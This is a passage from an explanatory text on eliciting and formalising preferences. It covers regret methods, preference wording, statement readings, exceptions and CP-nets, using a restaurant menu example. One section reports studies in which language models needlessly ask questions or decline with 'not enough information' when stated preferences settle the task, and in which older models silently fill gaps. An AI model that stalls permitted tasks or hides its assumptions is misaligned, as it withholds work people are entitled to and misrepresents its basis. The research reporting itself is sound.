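Braziunas and Boutilier tested a similar shortcut on a car-rental problem with 26 features and about 61 billion possible configurations. They simulated 20 users with random preferences and compared six ways of choosing questions. Five of the six reduced the minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, and the program needed only about a second between questions. The sixth used only comparisons of partial outcomes, the easiest kind of question. These were very effective for about the first ten questions, but then became less effective than questions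 involving gambles. Only methods that also asked about complete cars reduced the regret to zero. The simulated users never misunderstood a question or changed their minds, so the results show how much information can be gained from the questions, not how well people would answer them.

Viappiani identifies wrong answers as a limitation of the method. In the menu example, suppose function D describes the diner, who accidentally picks t2 instead of t1. The program discards D, recommends t2 and reports a possible loss of at most 1, when the true loss is 6. Such errors are realistic, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants went against their own stated preferences in 14% of cases. A Bayesian method handles errors better because it gives each utility function a probability, so an unexpected answer makes a function less likely without ruling it out. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective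 combinatorial optimization* (2020) keeps the structure of the regret method but replaces the worst-case loss with an expected loss. *VISTA* (2026) applies a related idea to surveys. After each answer, it picks the question that should reveal most about how the person would answer other questions of interest, and it can stop earlier for some people than for others.

A small regret also applies only to the options on offer. If the diner had picked t1 in the example, functions A and D would remain, and both rank t1 first, so the regret would be zero. But if t1 then sold out, the program would have to choose between t2 and t7, and A and D disagree strongly about those two. Even the safer choice, t7, could have a regret of 3 points. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) therefore tries to learn the weights that people give to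 different goals, which remain useful when the available policies change. A program that must produce a full preference order has the same problem, since it has to determine much more than which option to recommend first.

### Finding preference statements in ordinary language

All these methods assume that people answer in a form the program can use. Patel studied how people express preferences in their own words, starting with 71 typed French conversations in which people asked an operator to help them find businesses in Paris. Patel marked 206 expressions of preference and collected the words that signalled them: 45 verbs, such as "prefer" and "need", and 29 other words, such as "more", "very" and "not". Tags on these other words showed whether they made a comparison, reversed the meaning or changed its strength.

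One conversation shows why a list of preferences may not be enough. A person wanted to eat in the west of Paris and asked for something exotic but not too spicy. The operator offered four restaurants, and the person chose the Hungarian one, then noticed that it wasn't in the west. It was the only Hungarian restaurant in the city, so the person asked for a Russian one instead, and the operator found one in the 15th arrondissement. Location evidently mattered more to the person than which of the two cuisines they ate. Patel argues that the operator could have avoided the mistake by asking how important each preference was, although the operator had also forgotten the location.

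Patel then turned the signal words into sentence templates and tried them on new material, in which 56 people answered nine questions about buying a laptop. A partly automatic search found 535 preference expressions:

| Template | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, not a number | "Not very" (is portability necessary?) | 33.1% |
| Direct answer, a number | A maximum price | 33.6% |
| Preference verb with one feature | "The laptop needs to have good speakers" | 18.1% |
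| One value against another | "I would prefer Windows 8 to MacOS" | 8.9% |
| Preference with a condition | "It's not as important if I own an external hard drive" | 5.2% |

Only about 14% of the expressions were explicit comparisons or conditional preferences, the forms that preference languages take as input. Two-thirds were direct answers that make no sense without the question. A program that collects preferences through conversation therefore has to build many of the statements by combining its question with a short reply. People might compare more often if they were asked to, since most of the questions here were about one feature at a time.

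Patel also linked a statement's wording to how it should be read. "Definitely" suggests that the person allows no exceptions, "everything else being the same" limits the comparison to otherwise equal options, and "but" or "however" often introduces an exception. These links are plausible but untested, because Patel didn't measure how often the templates classified an expression correctly. Patel takes the rise from 206 expressions to 535, from fewer conversations, as evidence that language processing made the questioning more accurate. A simpler explanation is that the laptop study asked 56 people nine questions each, and nearly all of the 504 answers were about preferences.

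### Imagined situations

Another approach, from AI alignment research, is to pose a one-step hypothetical, a brief description that leads someone to imagine a situation and form a preference about it. A waiter might say, "We've just run out of white wine. Do you still want the fish?" A diner who normally drinks white wine with fish and red with meat then has to choose between t3 and t7, if both come with cake. The answer shows whether having fish matters more to the diner than having the right wine, without asking them to think about importance in the abstract.

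The method works best when the situation calls for a single comparison. Suppose ten firefighters could save a medieval relic from a burning cathedral, but there is a 10% chance that all ten would die. Some people would immediately object that no object is worth a life, which is one simple preference. Others would consider the value of historical objects, the feelings of millions of believers, the firefighters' acceptance of danger and the risk, which amounts to one expected death. Their final yes or no combines several preferences with views about how to weigh them. Recording only a "no" would not show that some of these people would say yes if the risk were lower. A program could find this out by changing one detail at a time, but each change requires another question.

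One-step hypotheticals have been proposed but not yet tested. The wording of the description may also affect the answer, as with other questions.

### Language models that ask the questions

Language models can hold the whole conversation, including deciding whether to ask anything. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision on 4,320 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. A model should act if some action is acceptable under every complete ranking that fits the stated preferences, and ask if no action is. In the menu example, it should act if the regret is zero and ask if the regret is above zero. Other tasks leave the goal uncertain or set requirements that no option can meet. When no option can meet the requirements, the model should propose the smallest permitted change.

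The tasks came in matched pairs, one where the model could act straight away and one where it had to ask or propose a change. A model that always intervened could get at most half the tasks right, and never both in a pair. GPT-6 Astra made the correct decision in 92.57% of tasks, and in both tasks of 85.56% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in tasks where it could have acted, so it failed to act in 14% of those tasks. It made the wrong decision in fewer than 1% of the tasks that needed intervention. Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors in tasks where it could have acted.

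The older models that Hosseini and colleagues tested had the opposite fault of filling gaps without saying so. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues listed asking as a possible response, whereas the models in the earlier study often had to notice for themselves that a question had no answer. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not enough information" as an option, models used it more often, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also began to choose it when the stated preferences settled the question. Instructions had a large effect in Li and colleagues' study too. On a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 76.67% of pairs under the original instructions and in 98.33% when the instructions specified what each response had to contain. Much of the unnecessary asking may therefore be easy to prevent.

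Questions also affect the people who answer them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation then followed their answers. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions. For example, one smart-lock task required installation within a week.

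People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, someone who saw that the recommendation respected their recent choice between installing the lock themselves and hiring an installer was apparently less likely to notice that it broke the deadline. The experiment can't show whether the questions or the better-tailored recommendations made people less careful, because the two always occurred together. Either way, accepting a recommendation unchanged doesn't necessarily confirm that the program understood the person's preferences.

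### Language models that translate or answer for people

Language models can also use a person's written description to answer a program's questions. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies this to assigning university courses. Students describe what they want in their own words, and a model then compares possible schedules on their behalf. The model often made mistakes when it was simply given a long description that mentioned many courses and asked for a comparison. It made fewer when it had to reason through a fixed series of steps. A second language model, rather than real students, wrote the descriptions from preferences the researchers had specified, so the method has not been tested on the vague or incomplete descriptions that real students might write.

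*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether answers of this kind agree with one another. Suppose a model reads a diner's description and estimates that the diner would pay up to $50 for t0 and $40 for t6. If both menus cost $35, the diner should find t0 better by $10. The researchers could also ask the model how much the price of t0 would have to rise before the diner no longer cared which menu they got. A single utility function can fit both kinds of answer only if this answer is also $10.

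They ran tests of this kind on six language models, with flights, apartments and hotel rooms in place of menus. The answers disagreed widely, especially between the two types of question. The researchers averaged repeated answers to the same question, so random variation doesn't explain the disagreements. The result resembles the beach clean-up experiment, in which choosing and matching led to different preferences. The disagreement doesn't show which type of answer is closer to what the person wants. But it is a serious problem for methods that keep only the utility functions consistent with every answer, since contradictory answers could rule out every function.

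It may be safer to have the language model translate requirements and preferences into a formal problem, and leave the reasoning to a conventional solver. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) reports that language models did this translation effectively but were unreliable when they had to find the best solution themselves. How well the approach worked depended on the type of problem and the complexity of the preferences.

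Choices can also be translated into statements. A diner who picks t0 over t6 hasn't said whether the fish or the white wine decided it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has language models propose reasons for such choices in plain language, and people can then correct those reasons. In the paper, this feedback could improve predictions of people's choices, and it consistently made people more willing to endorse the program's account of their preferences.

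## What "I prefer fish to meat" says about whole menus

A program needs a reading of "I prefer fish to meat" to work out what the statement implies about the fish menus (t0 to t3) and the meat menus (t4 to t7). The diner may mean that any fish menu is better than any meat menu, that a fish menu is better than a meat menu with the same wine and dessert, or only that the best menu has fish.

### When the descriptions overlap

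Some statements cause a problem even before the program chooses a reading. "I prefer fish to red wine" compares the fish menus (t0 to t3) with the red-wine menus (t2, t3, t6 and t7). Menus t2 and t3 are in both groups, and no menu can be better than itself.

Halldén and von Wright removed the overlap by reading "A over B" as a comparison between outcomes that have A but not B and outcomes that have B but not A. Da Silva Neves and Kaci call this rule von Wright's expansion principle. Under it, "fish over red wine" compares t0 and t1 (fish with white wine) with t6 and t7 (meat with red wine). The rule makes no difference to "fish over meat", because no menu has both.

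Von Wright explained preferences in terms of changes to the current situation, an account summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025). A diner who prefers fish to red wine could be in any of four situations:

- With fish and red wine on the table, the diner would rather give up the red wine than the fish.
- With fish and white wine, the diner would rather keep both than switch to meat and red wine.
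- With meat and red wine, the diner would rather switch to fish and white wine than keep both.
- With meat and white wine, the diner would rather gain the fish without the red wine than the red wine without the fish.

Each time, the diner is comparing fish and white wine with meat and red wine, just as the rule requires.

The rule fails when one description includes the other. Bienvenu and colleagues give the example of preferring "I work hard and earn a lot of money" to "I work hard". Nobody can do the first without the second, so the preferred side is empty. In 1989, Sven Ove Hansson proposed keeping the whole description if removing the overlap would leave nothing. The statement then compares working hard and earning a lot with working hard and not earning a lot, which is surely what the speaker meant.

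The logician Jennings concluded that the rule describes choice rather than preference, according to *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008). Kaci classes "fish over red wine" as a statement of importance, since it compares values of two different variables. She still treats it like any other preference statement because the rule applies in the same way.

### Five readings

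The expansion rule determines which menus are on each side of a statement, but not how the two sides compare. Kaci analyses five readings of the comparison. In the table below, x is a menu on the preferred side and y is a menu on the other side. ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one".

| Reading | What "fish over meat" requires | In symbols | Strict rankings that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
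| Strong | Every fish menu is better than every meat menu. | ∀x ∀y: x ≻ y | 576 (1.4%) |
| Ceteris paribus | Every fish menu is better than the meat menu with the same wine and dessert. | ∀x ∀y: x ≻ y if x and y match on every variable the statement doesn't mention | 2,520 (6.3%) |
| Optimistic | At least one fish menu is better than every meat menu. | ∃x ∀y: x ≻ y | 20,160 (50%) |
| Pessimistic | At least one meat menu is worse than every fish menu. | ∃y ∀x: x ≻ y | 20,160 (50%) |
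| Opportunistic | At least one fish menu is better than at least one meat menu. | ∃x ∃y: x ≻ y | 39,744 (98.6%) |

The last column shows how restrictive each reading is. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to rank eight menus without ties. The strong reading allows only those that put all four fish menus first, which gives 4! × 4! = 576. The ceteris paribus reading (Latin for "other things being equal") fixes the order within four pairs: t0 over t4, t1 over t5, t2 over t6 and t3 over t7. Each pair halves the number of rankings, so one in sixteen remains. The optimistic reading requires only that the top menu has fish, and the pessimistic reading only that the bottom menu has meat. The opportunistic reading excludes only the 576 rankings that put all the meat menus first.

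In a total preorder, four of the readings amount to a single comparison between extremes:

- Strong: the worst fish menu is better than the best meat menu.
- Optimistic: the best fish menu is better than the best meat menu.
- Pessimistic: the worst fish menu is better than the worst meat menu.
- Opportunistic: the best fish menu is better than the worst meat menu.

The strong reading implies the other four. If every fish menu is better than every meat menu, then each fish menu is better than its meat counterpart, and any fish or meat menu can be the "at least one" in the three weaker readings. In a total preorder, the ceteris paribus reading also implies those three. If t5 is the best meat menu, its fish counterpart, t1, is better than t5 and therefore better than every meat menu, as the optimistic reading requires. Similarly, the worst fish menu is better than its meat counterpart, so that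 meat menu is worse than every fish menu, as the pessimistic reading requires. Either of these two readings implies the opportunistic one.

These five are a selection. Van Benthem and colleagues define eight relations by varying the quantifiers and allowing "at least as good as" in place of "better than". In *Reasoning With Various Kinds of Preferences*, Kaci and van der Torre (2008) distinguish sixteen kinds of preference statement.

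No single reading suits every speaker. As da Silva Neves and Kaci point out, someone who avoids meat would take any fish meal over any meat meal, so the ceteris paribus reading is too weak for them. It leaves fish with cake and meat with ice cream incomparable, whatever the wine. The strong reading is far too strong for someone who only slightly prefers fish, because it ranks fish with the wrong wine and dessert above a perfect meat menu.

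### Two preferences at once

Under the strong reading, a diner's second preference can contradict the first. Suppose the diner prefers fish to meat and white wine to red. "Fish over meat" puts t3 (fish, red wine, cake) above t5 (meat, white wine, cake), but "white over red" puts t5 above t3, so no order can satisfy both preferences.

The same conflict arises between any two unconditional preferences about different variables. One outcome has only the first variable's preferred value, another has only the second's, and the two statements rank these outcomes in opposite orders. Under the strong reading, a diner can therefore state an unconditional preference about only one variable. Conditional preferences cause fewer conflicts. For example, "with fish, white wine over red" compares t0 and t1 with t2 and t3, and doesn't conflict with "fish over meat". So the strong reading suits people with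 a clear order of priorities, such as the dish first and then the wine that goes with it.

The other four readings allow both unconditional preferences. This order satisfies them under the ceteris paribus reading, and so under the three weaker readings too:

| Level | Menus |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | t0, t1 (fish, white wine) |
| 2 | t2, t3 (fish, red wine), t4, t5 (meat, white wine) |
| 3 | t6, t7 (meat, red wine) |

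The ceteris paribus reading doesn't compare t3 with t5, because they differ in both dish and wine, so an order could also put either above the other instead of tying them on level 2.

### A preference with an exception

People often state a general preference and then an exception. Kaci gives the example of a diner who prefers fish to meat, but prefers meat to fish if the wine is red. These preferences are reasonable together, and a good reading should be able to represent both.

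The strong and ceteris paribus readings can't accommodate both "fish over meat" and its exception. Under either reading, "fish over meat" puts t2 (fish, red wine, ice cream) above t6 (meat, red wine, ice cream), but the exception puts t6 above t2. Bacchus and Grove made this objection to ceteris paribus preferences in 1996, according to *A Non-Monotonic Logic for Specifying and Querying Preferences* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005).

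The optimistic and pessimistic readings both leave room for the exception. Kaci gives an order for each:

| Level | Optimistic reading | Pessimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | t0, t1 (fish, white wine) | t6, t7 (meat, red wine) |
| 2 | t4, t5, t6, t7 (all the meat menus) | t0, t1, t2, t3 (all the fish menus) |
| 3 | t2, t3 (fish, red wine) | t4, t5 (meat, white wine) |

In the optimistic order, t0 is better than every meat menu, which satisfies the general preference, and t6 is better than both menus with fish and red wine, which satisfies the exception. In the pessimistic order, t4 is worse than every fish menu, and t2 is worse than both menus with meat and red wine.

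A program would recommend fish with white wine from one order and meat with red wine from the other. The diner has never compared these two meals, so neither recommendation contradicts anything they said. Under the optimistic reading, every total preorder that satisfies the two statements puts fish with white wine at the top. The best fish menu must rank above all the meat menus, and it can't include red wine, because some meat menu ranks above every fish menu with red wine. This reading doesn't determine which menu comes last. Under the pessimistic reading, meat with white wine must come last, but the top place is open. The optimistic reading is therefore more useful for a program that has to make one good recommendation, while the pessimistic reading would help more with avoiding a bad meal.

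### Letting the exception win

Another solution keeps a stricter reading and gives the exception priority. Tan and Pearl (1994), in *Qualitative Decision Theory*, let more specific desires override general ones. Kaci describes how this works with the ceteris paribus reading. The program applies the most specific statement first, then accepts comparisons from more general statements only where they don't contradict it. The exception puts t6 above t2 and t7 above t3. From the general preference, the program then adds t0 above t4 and t1 above t5, but drops the two comparisons between menus with red wine.

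The program needs information about which statement is more specific. Kaci counts this as extra information that someone has to supply, but a program can sometimes calculate it. *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains* (Ciaccia, Martinenghi and Torlone, 2025) studies databases that arrange values from general to specific, so that Amarone comes under red wine. It defines one statement as more specific than another if all its comparisons reverse comparisons made by the other, but the other also makes comparisons that it doesn't reverse. Suppose someone prefers white wine to red but prefers Amarone to white. The second preference is more specific, so the program rewrites the first as "white wine over any red except Amarone".

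These statements mean only that one thing is at least as good as another, so an unresolved conflict between them produces a tie rather than a contradiction. In a list of six bottles, the two statements about wine at first leave five bottles that no other bottle beats, because the two Amarones tie with the two white wines. Rewriting the statements leaves only three unbeaten, the two Amarones and a Canaiolo that neither statement covers.

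The same rule can rescue the strong reading in the menu example. The strong reading of "fish over meat" makes sixteen comparisons, and the exception reverses four of them (t2 and t3 against t6 and t7). The other twelve stand. Together they give the following order, in which only the choice of dessert is open:

1. Fish with white wine (t0, t1)
2. Meat with red wine (t6, t7)
3. Fish with red wine (t2, t3)
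4. Meat with white wine (t4, t5)

This order also satisfies both original statements under either the optimistic or the pessimistic reading. The ceteris paribus version of the repair is much more cautious. It makes four comparisons and leaves open whether fish with white wine is better than meat with red.

Ciaccia and colleagues prove, however, that no method can always remove every conflict of this kind and also keep the preferences transitive. In their example, someone finds any autumn day at least as good as any September day, but makes an exception by finding 10 September at least as good as 10 October. The general statement ranks 10 October at least as high as 10 September, and the exception removes that comparison. But 30 September is both an autumn day and a September day, so the general statement still ranks 10 October at least as high as 30 September, and 30 September at least as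 high as 10 September. By transitivity, 10 October again ranks at least as high as 10 September, which is the comparison the exception removed.

Ciaccia and colleagues keep transitivity because without it the preferences can run in a circle and leave no best option. Their method alternates between removing conflicts and adding the comparisons that follow by transitivity. They show that only two sequences of these steps end with transitive preferences and as few conflicts as possible. The two sequences can lead to very different recommendations, although in common practical cases one usually resolves more conflicts.

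### All else being normal

A third solution interprets "ceteris paribus" as "all other things being normal" instead of "all other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who prefers red wine to white, other things being equal, would still refuse a poisoned glass of red. The speaker probably meant that the preference applies in normal circumstances. Van Benthem and colleagues distinguish the two interpretations and give the example of preferring red wine to white unless one is eating fish. If the normal circumstances are meals without fish, the statement means that red is better than white at those meals, and it implies nothing about meals with fish.

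For Kaci's diner, the general preference becomes "with any wine except red, fish over meat". This no longer conflicts with the exception and gives the same result as the specificity rule.

The two repairs can give different results when the exception is narrower. Suppose the diner prefers meat to fish only when the meal has both red wine and cake. The specificity rule reverses the order of t3 and t7 but keeps t2 (fish, red wine, ice cream) above t6 (meat, red wine, ice cream). If the program's designer has instead declared red wine abnormal, the general preference doesn't apply to t2 and t6, and they remain incomparable.

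The result depends heavily on the list of normal circumstances, which the logic doesn't provide. Van Benthem and colleagues leave the list to whoever builds the model, and note that there may be infinitely many normal conditions or that nobody may know them all. A fuller treatment would also have to represent what people believe is normal. *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) presents a logic of this kind, with statements about preference and about normality. For a restaurant program, the specificity rule seems more practical because it needs only the statements that diners make anyway.

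### Preferences that specificity cannot reconcile

Boella and van der Torre report a second objection from Bacchus and Grove, which applies to most logics of preference. They held that three statements of the following form should be consistent:

- p over not-p
- q over not-q
- not both p and q, over both

Suppose a diner would rather have a starter than no starter, and a dessert than no dessert, but finds the two together too much and would prefer any other meal to one with both. These preferences are reasonable. The diner might rank meals with only a starter or only a dessert first, then a meal with neither, then a meal with both.

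Only the opportunistic reading allows all three statements to hold together. Under the ceteris paribus reading, the first statement ranks both courses above dessert alone, and the third ranks dessert alone above both. The strong reading leads to the same contradiction. Under the optimistic reading, the first two statements require the best meal to include both a starter and a dessert, which the third rules out. Under the pessimistic reading, the first two statements rank a meal with neither course last, while the third ranks a meal with both last.

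The specificity rule doesn't help either, because the third statement is not more specific than the first or the second. It reverses a different comparison from each, but it also makes comparisons that reverse nothing in either statement.

Boella and van der Torre respond with a minimal logic in which any set of stated preferences is consistent. To make it useful in practice, they add a second logic for asking questions about preferences and a non-monotonic mechanism for drawing conclusions that later statements can cancel. Never rejecting what a person says is an advantage with statements like these, but it also means the logic can't use contradictions to detect mistakes, such as when a diner says "fish over meat" and later "meat over fish" by accident.

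### What follows from a statement

Readings also differ in what a program may infer from the statements it has. A diner who prefers fish to red wine and cake to red wine might be expected to prefer "fish or cake" to red wine. Kaci tested the five readings against nine such principles, called postulates, most of them borrowed or adapted from earlier work on preference logic and non-monotonic reasoning:

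| Postulate | Rule | Menu example | Readings that satisfy it, according to Kaci's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | A over B rules out B over A. | "Fish over meat" rules out "meat over fish". | All except opportunistic |
| Syntax independence | Logically equivalent descriptions are interchangeable. | "Fish" can become "fish with white wine, or fish with red wine". | All except ceteris paribus |
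| Left composition | If A over C and B over C, then (A or B) over C. | If fish over red wine and cake over red wine, then fish or cake over red wine. | Strong, optimistic |
| Left decomposition | If (A or B) over C, then A over C and B over C. | If fish or cake over red wine, then fish over red wine and cake over red wine. | Pessimistic |
| Right composition | If A over B and A over C, then A over (B or C). | If fish over cake and fish over red wine, then fish over cake or red wine. | Strong, pessimistic |
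| Right decomposition | If A over (B or C), then A over B and A over C. | If fish over cake or red wine, then fish over cake and fish over red wine. | Optimistic |
| Preference independence | If A over B, then (A or C) over (B or C). | If fish over meat, then "fish, or white wine and cake" over "meat, or white wine and cake". | Strong, ceteris paribus |
| Left weakening | If A over B, then any special case of A over B. | If fish over red wine, then fish with cake over red wine. | Pessimistic |
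| Right weakening | If A over B, then A over any special case of B. | If fish over red wine, then fish over red wine with cake. | Optimistic |

Most of the pattern depends on whether an inference adds menus to a side or removes them. The optimistic reading compares the best menus on each side. Adding menus to the preferred side cannot make its best menu worse, and removing menus from the other side cannot make its best menu better, so the statement still holds after either change. The pessimistic reading compares the worst menus, so the statement still holds if menus are removed from the preferred side or added to the other. Under the strong reading, it still holds if menus are removed from either side, as long as neither becomes empty.

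The opportunistic reading does badly because it is so easy to satisfy. It doesn't even satisfy coherence, because "fish over meat" and "meat over fish" are both true whenever a ranking interleaves fish and meat menus, as 97% of strict rankings do. Kaci still considers it useful in some other settings.

### Which failures matter

Many of the failures in Kaci's table arise only when descriptions on opposite sides of a preference overlap, as fish and red wine do. People more often compare things that exclude each other, such as two main dishes. Here the strong reading satisfies all nine postulates. The ceteris paribus reading also allows all four kinds of composition and decomposition, as long as every description is a value of the same variable.

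Some failures remain even then. Suppose the restaurant adds pasta as a third main dish. Under the pessimistic reading, "fish over pasta or meat" is true if the worst meat menu is below every fish menu, even if every pasta menu is above every fish menu. The program therefore can't infer that the diner prefers fish to pasta. This is hard to accept, because that inference, called right decomposition, is part of one of von Wright's basic principles. Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate it with someone who prefers flying to taking a bus or a train, and so must prefer flying to each of them.

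The optimistic reading has the opposite problem. It makes "fish or pasta over meat" true if one fish menu is at the top, even if all the pasta menus are at the bottom. A diner who says this almost certainly means that both fish and pasta are better than meat. The readings that handle exceptions best therefore don't support some ordinary conclusions, so a program that uses them shouldn't split "or" statements automatically.

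Kaci's text lists left decomposition as a property of the strong reading, but the table doesn't. The menu example shows that the table is right. "Fish or cake over red wine" compares the white-wine menus that have fish or cake (t0, t1 and t5) with the only red-wine menu that has neither (t6). Under the strong reading, an order with t7 (meat, red wine, cake) at the top, t6 at the bottom and all the other menus in between satisfies this statement. But it doesn't satisfy "fish over red wine", which requires t0 and t1 to be better than t7. The first statement therefore doesn't imply the second, so left decomposition fails.

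Left composition does hold, so the text probably reverses the rule by mistake. Any menu on the preferred side of "fish or cake over red wine" is on the preferred side of at least one of "fish over red wine" and "cake over red wine", and t6 is on the other side of both.

### What ceteris paribus holds equal

The table also credits the ceteris paribus reading with preference independence. By Kaci's own definition of the reading, this is incorrect. Take a diner who cares most about having white wine and then about having fish:

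| Level | Menus |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | t0, t1 (fish, white wine) |
| 2 | t4, t5 (meat, white wine) |
| 3 | t2, t3 (fish, red wine) |
| 4 | t6, t7 (meat, red wine) |

This order satisfies "fish over meat" under the ceteris paribus reading, since each fish menu ranks above the meat menu with the same wine and dessert. If we add "or white wine and cake" to both sides, t1 and t5 appear on both, because they have white wine and cake. The expansion rule removes them, which leaves t0, t2 and t3 to compare with t4, t6 and t7.

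This reading holds equal only the variables that a statement doesn't mention. The new statement mentions wine and dessert, so nothing is left to hold equal, and all three fish menus have to be better than all three meat menus. Adding the same words to both sides has therefore turned a ceteris paribus comparison into a strong one. The inference fails because the order above has t4 (meat, white wine, ice cream) above t2 (fish, red wine, ice cream). If wine and dessert still had to match, the new statement would require only t0 over t4, t2 over t6 and t3 over t7, all of which are true.

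The inference works if the program holds the same variables equal from premise to conclusion. Van Benthem and colleagues make this assumption when they test von Wright's principles, though they note that the set of variables held equal could change during an argument. Kaci's table may rest on the same assumption, but the definition of the reading doesn't include it.

Syntax independence fails for a similar reason. "Fish with white wine, or fish with red wine" describes the same menus as "fish", but it mentions wine. If a diner uses the longer description, the program no longer holds the wine equal, so "fish over meat" now requires t2 to be better than t4. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a remedy that Doyle, Shoham and Wellman used in 1991, in which the program holds equal every variable that is irrelevant to the descriptions, even if they mention it. Wine is irrelevant here because the longer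 description fits a fish menu whichever wine comes with it.

This remedy doesn't restore preference independence, since wine and dessert affect whether a menu fits "fish, or white wine and cake". A more general solution is to include in each statement a list of the things held equal, as van Benthem and colleagues and Bienvenu and colleagues do in their respective logics. The program can then keep the list unchanged when it draws a conclusion, and the diner's wording no longer determines which menus the program compares.

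## Preferences with everything else equal, and conditional preference networks

While choosing a table for the living room, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson told his wife, "A round table is better than a square one." According to the story quoted in *CP-nets*, he meant that a round table is better than a square one that doesn't differ significantly in height, wood, finish, price and so on. Hansson thought most preferences people express or act on are of this type. The ceteris paribus ("all else equal") reading formalizes this idea, and conditional preference networks (CP-nets) build on it.

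### What counts as equal

Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, consider a program that ignores the "everything else equal" part and uses a softer version of the strong reading, in which "fish over meat" means that every fish menu is at least as good as every meat menu. Because this version allows ties, two unconditional preferences about different variables no longer contradict each other, but nearly all menus end up tied.

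Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat, white wine to red, and cake to ice cream, and each preference is read to mean that any menu with the preferred item is at least as good as any menu without it. Menu t1 has all three favourites and ranks first, t6 has none and ranks last, and the other six menus tie. For example, t0 (fish, white, ice cream) is at least as good as t2 (fish, red, ice cream) because it has white wine. In turn, t2 is at least as good as t7 (meat, red, cake) because it has fish, and t7 is at least as good as t0 because it has cake. These three menus therefore tie, even though t0 has two favourites and the others have only one. Doyle and Wellman prove that this reading never produces more than three levels, however many preferences of this kind the person adds.

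The remedy is to compare only outcomes that are otherwise equal. If "equal" means having the same values on all other variables, this works well for menus but is too strict for tables, because Hansson's remark would not apply to two tables whose prices differ by one dollar.

Doyle and Wellman define "everything else equal" more loosely. For each comparison, an equivalence relation determines which outcomes count as the same in other respects, and this relation can change with the context. Someone furnishing a living room might treat all tables between $200 and $300 as equal in price, while someone furnishing a workshop might also ignore the colour of the wood. Requiring outcomes to match on every other variable is a special case.

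An equivalence relation has to be transitive, so it can't quite capture Hansson's "not significantly different". If a gap of $20 is insignificant, a $200 table matches a $215 table, which matches a $230 table, but the $200 and $230 tables don't match. Price bands avoid this problem, but their boundaries are arbitrary. With a boundary at $300, tables at $299 and $301 fall into different bands. Someone also has to choose the bands, because a remark about round tables doesn't specify them.

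### Naming the facts held equal

Van Benthem and colleagues make this choice explicit by attaching to a preference a list of what must stay the same. In their example, borrowed from von Wright, a person prefers a raincoat to an umbrella as long as the boots stay the same. This person would take the raincoat if both options or neither came with boots, but would rather have an umbrella with boots than a raincoat without them. These preferences are consistent when "boots" is on the list.

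The list determines how much a statement implies. "Fish over meat" can make anything from four to sixteen comparisons:

| Facts held equal | Comparisons | Which fish menus beat which meat menus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Every fish menu beats every meat menu |
| Dessert | 8 | Each fish menu beats both meat menus with the same dessert |
| Wine and dessert | 4 | t0 beats t4, t1 beats t5, t2 beats t6, t3 beats t7 |
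| Dessert, and whether the wine suits the dish | 4 | t0 beats t6, t1 beats t7, t2 beats t4, t3 beats t5 |

An empty list gives the strong reading, and a list of all other variables gives the usual ceteris paribus reading. The last row is possible because the list may contain any fact that the language can describe, in this case "fish with white wine, or meat with red wine". Many diners who say they prefer fish probably have this comparison in mind, with a suitable wine on both sides. The last row has no comparisons in common with the row above it.

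If the list is finite, a program doesn't need the new notation. It can split the outcomes into groups according to which listed facts are true, and compare outcomes only within each group. With k facts there are up to 2ᵏ groups, so the list mainly saves space and makes the assumption explicit. Infinite lists, which a restaurant never needs, are more difficult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a complete set of axioms for them was still an open problem in 2025.

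### From independence to a network

CP-nets don't let the speaker choose the list. They always hold every other variable equal, and gain their efficiency from a property called preferential independence. Divide the variables into two sets, X and Y. X is preferentially independent of Y if, for all values x₁ and x₂ of X and all values y₁ and y₂ of Y,

x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂.

The preference between x₁ and x₂ stays the same whatever values of Y the two outcomes share. For example, the dish is independent of wine and dessert if a diner who prefers fish with white wine and cake also prefers it with the other three combinations of wine and dessert. The answer to one question about the dish therefore gives the diner's preference in four pairs of menus.

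Often the preference does change, but only with some of the other variables. If Z is the set of variables that matter, X is conditionally independent of the remaining variables Y given Z when, for every value z of Z,

x₁y₁z ≽ x₂y₁z if and only if x₁y₂z ≽ x₂y₂z.

A diner may want white wine with fish and red wine with meat, whatever the dessert. This preference about wine is conditionally independent of dessert given the main course.

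Besides its tables, a CP-net has a graph with one node per variable. Each variable has arrows coming from its parents, the variables that affect the preference about it.

An order over the outcomes satisfies the network if it matches every entry in every table when everything else is equal. The network ranks one outcome above another only if every such order does. If these orders rank two outcomes differently, the network does not rank that pair.

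### Four meals with nothing left open

The smallest interesting example in *CP-nets* has two variables, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. With fish soup, the diner prefers white wine, and with vegetable soup, red. Each table entry compares meals that differ in one variable:

- The soup table puts fish soup with white wine above vegetable soup with white wine.
- It also puts fish soup with red wine above vegetable soup with red wine.
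- The wine table puts fish soup with white wine above fish soup with red wine.
- It also puts vegetable soup with red wine above vegetable soup with white wine.

Three of these comparisons link up into a chain:

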